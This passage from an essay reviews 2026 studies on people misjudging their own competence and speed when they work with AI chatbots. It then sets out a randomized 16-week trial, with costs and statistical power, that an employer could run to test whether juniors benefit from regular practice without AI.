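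An ordinary chatbot may make people overconfident. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people used one of four chatbots to learn about a concept and solve a puzzle. On average, those with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded their explanations at only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. Each group had only about 21 people, and chance could explain the differences in these grades. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less overconfident without one.

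People also misjudge work they have just done with AI. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), AI raised scores on logical reasoning problems by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

But people sometimes underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions. Every group underestimated its score on the later unaided test, and having AI made no significant difference. The Middlebury students also thought they had got 37% to 38% of the second test right, when the average was 51%. An employer therefore can't correct people's self-assessments by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error isn't always in the same direction.

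People may still benefit from seeing a record of what they did. Some participants in the fractions experiment got regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about 50%. Awarding more points for using less help made no detectable difference.

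### A trial an employer could run

Suppose a firm hires 60 juniors a year and wants to know whether they should spend four hours a week working without AI. It could find out in 16 weeks:

1. **Test everyone before they get the tool.** Each junior spends an hour producing a piece of work without AI and half an hour finding errors in an AI draft, also without AI. They then check another draft with AI available, since that is how they will normally work.
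2. **Assign the practice at random.** The firm pairs juniors with similar scores and tosses a coin. One of each pair uses AI as usual, and the other works without it for four hours a week.
3. **Record hours and finished work for 12 weeks.** The firm shouldn't rely on people's impressions of speed. METR's developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI when they took 86.
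4. **Test everyone again in week 12 and week 16.** Between these tests, both groups follow the same rules, so the last test shows whether any advantage persists. Each test uses new cases and some unfamiliar kinds of error. The firm prepares three versions and gives them to different people in a different order, in case one is harder.
5. **Supervise the tests and hide names from the markers.** Two senior employees mark each test without knowing who was in which group. Small prizes give people a reason to try, but managers never see individual results, and the scores don't affect anyone's pay or promotion.
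6. **Compare the groups as assigned.** The analysis adjusts for the first test and keeps people who broke the rules in their original groups.

With invented but plausible hourly rates, the trial would cost about $1,460 per junior:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors' time in the tests | 60 people × 6 hours × $50 | $18,000 |
| Writing the tests | 40 hours × $150 | $6,000 |
| Marking | 180 tests × 2 markers × 15 minutes × $150 an hour | $13,500 |
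| Organising and analysis | 40 hours × $100 | $4,000 |
| Prizes | 30 × $100 | $3,000 |
| Work lost during practice without AI | 30 people × 48 hours × 60% × $50 | $43,200 |
| Total | | $87,700 |

The 60% loss assumes that people work as slowly without AI as Junior B did in the first month, taking 10 hours instead of 4. It would shrink if practice made them faster. For comparison, Shen and Tamkin paid each participant $150 for about an hour, or $7,800 for the 52 people in their main study, not counting four pilots.

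With 30 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.5 SD or more, and only if the first test predicts later scores well (a correlation of about 0.7). It would probably miss a gap of 0.2 SD, the size found in the larger experiments on pupils and fractions. Detecting a gap that small would take about 200 people per group, so several firms in the same industry would have to use the same tests and pool their results. If a single firm found no clear difference, that wouldn't show that the practice is useless.

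A firm that only wants to know how its staff would cope without AI could give 20 of them, chosen at random, a two-hour test without it. This would cost about $2,000 in staff time and $1,500 in marking, plus the cost of writing the test. The results would show which tasks they can't do on their own, whether they lost the skill or never learned it, but not whether AI caused the weakness.
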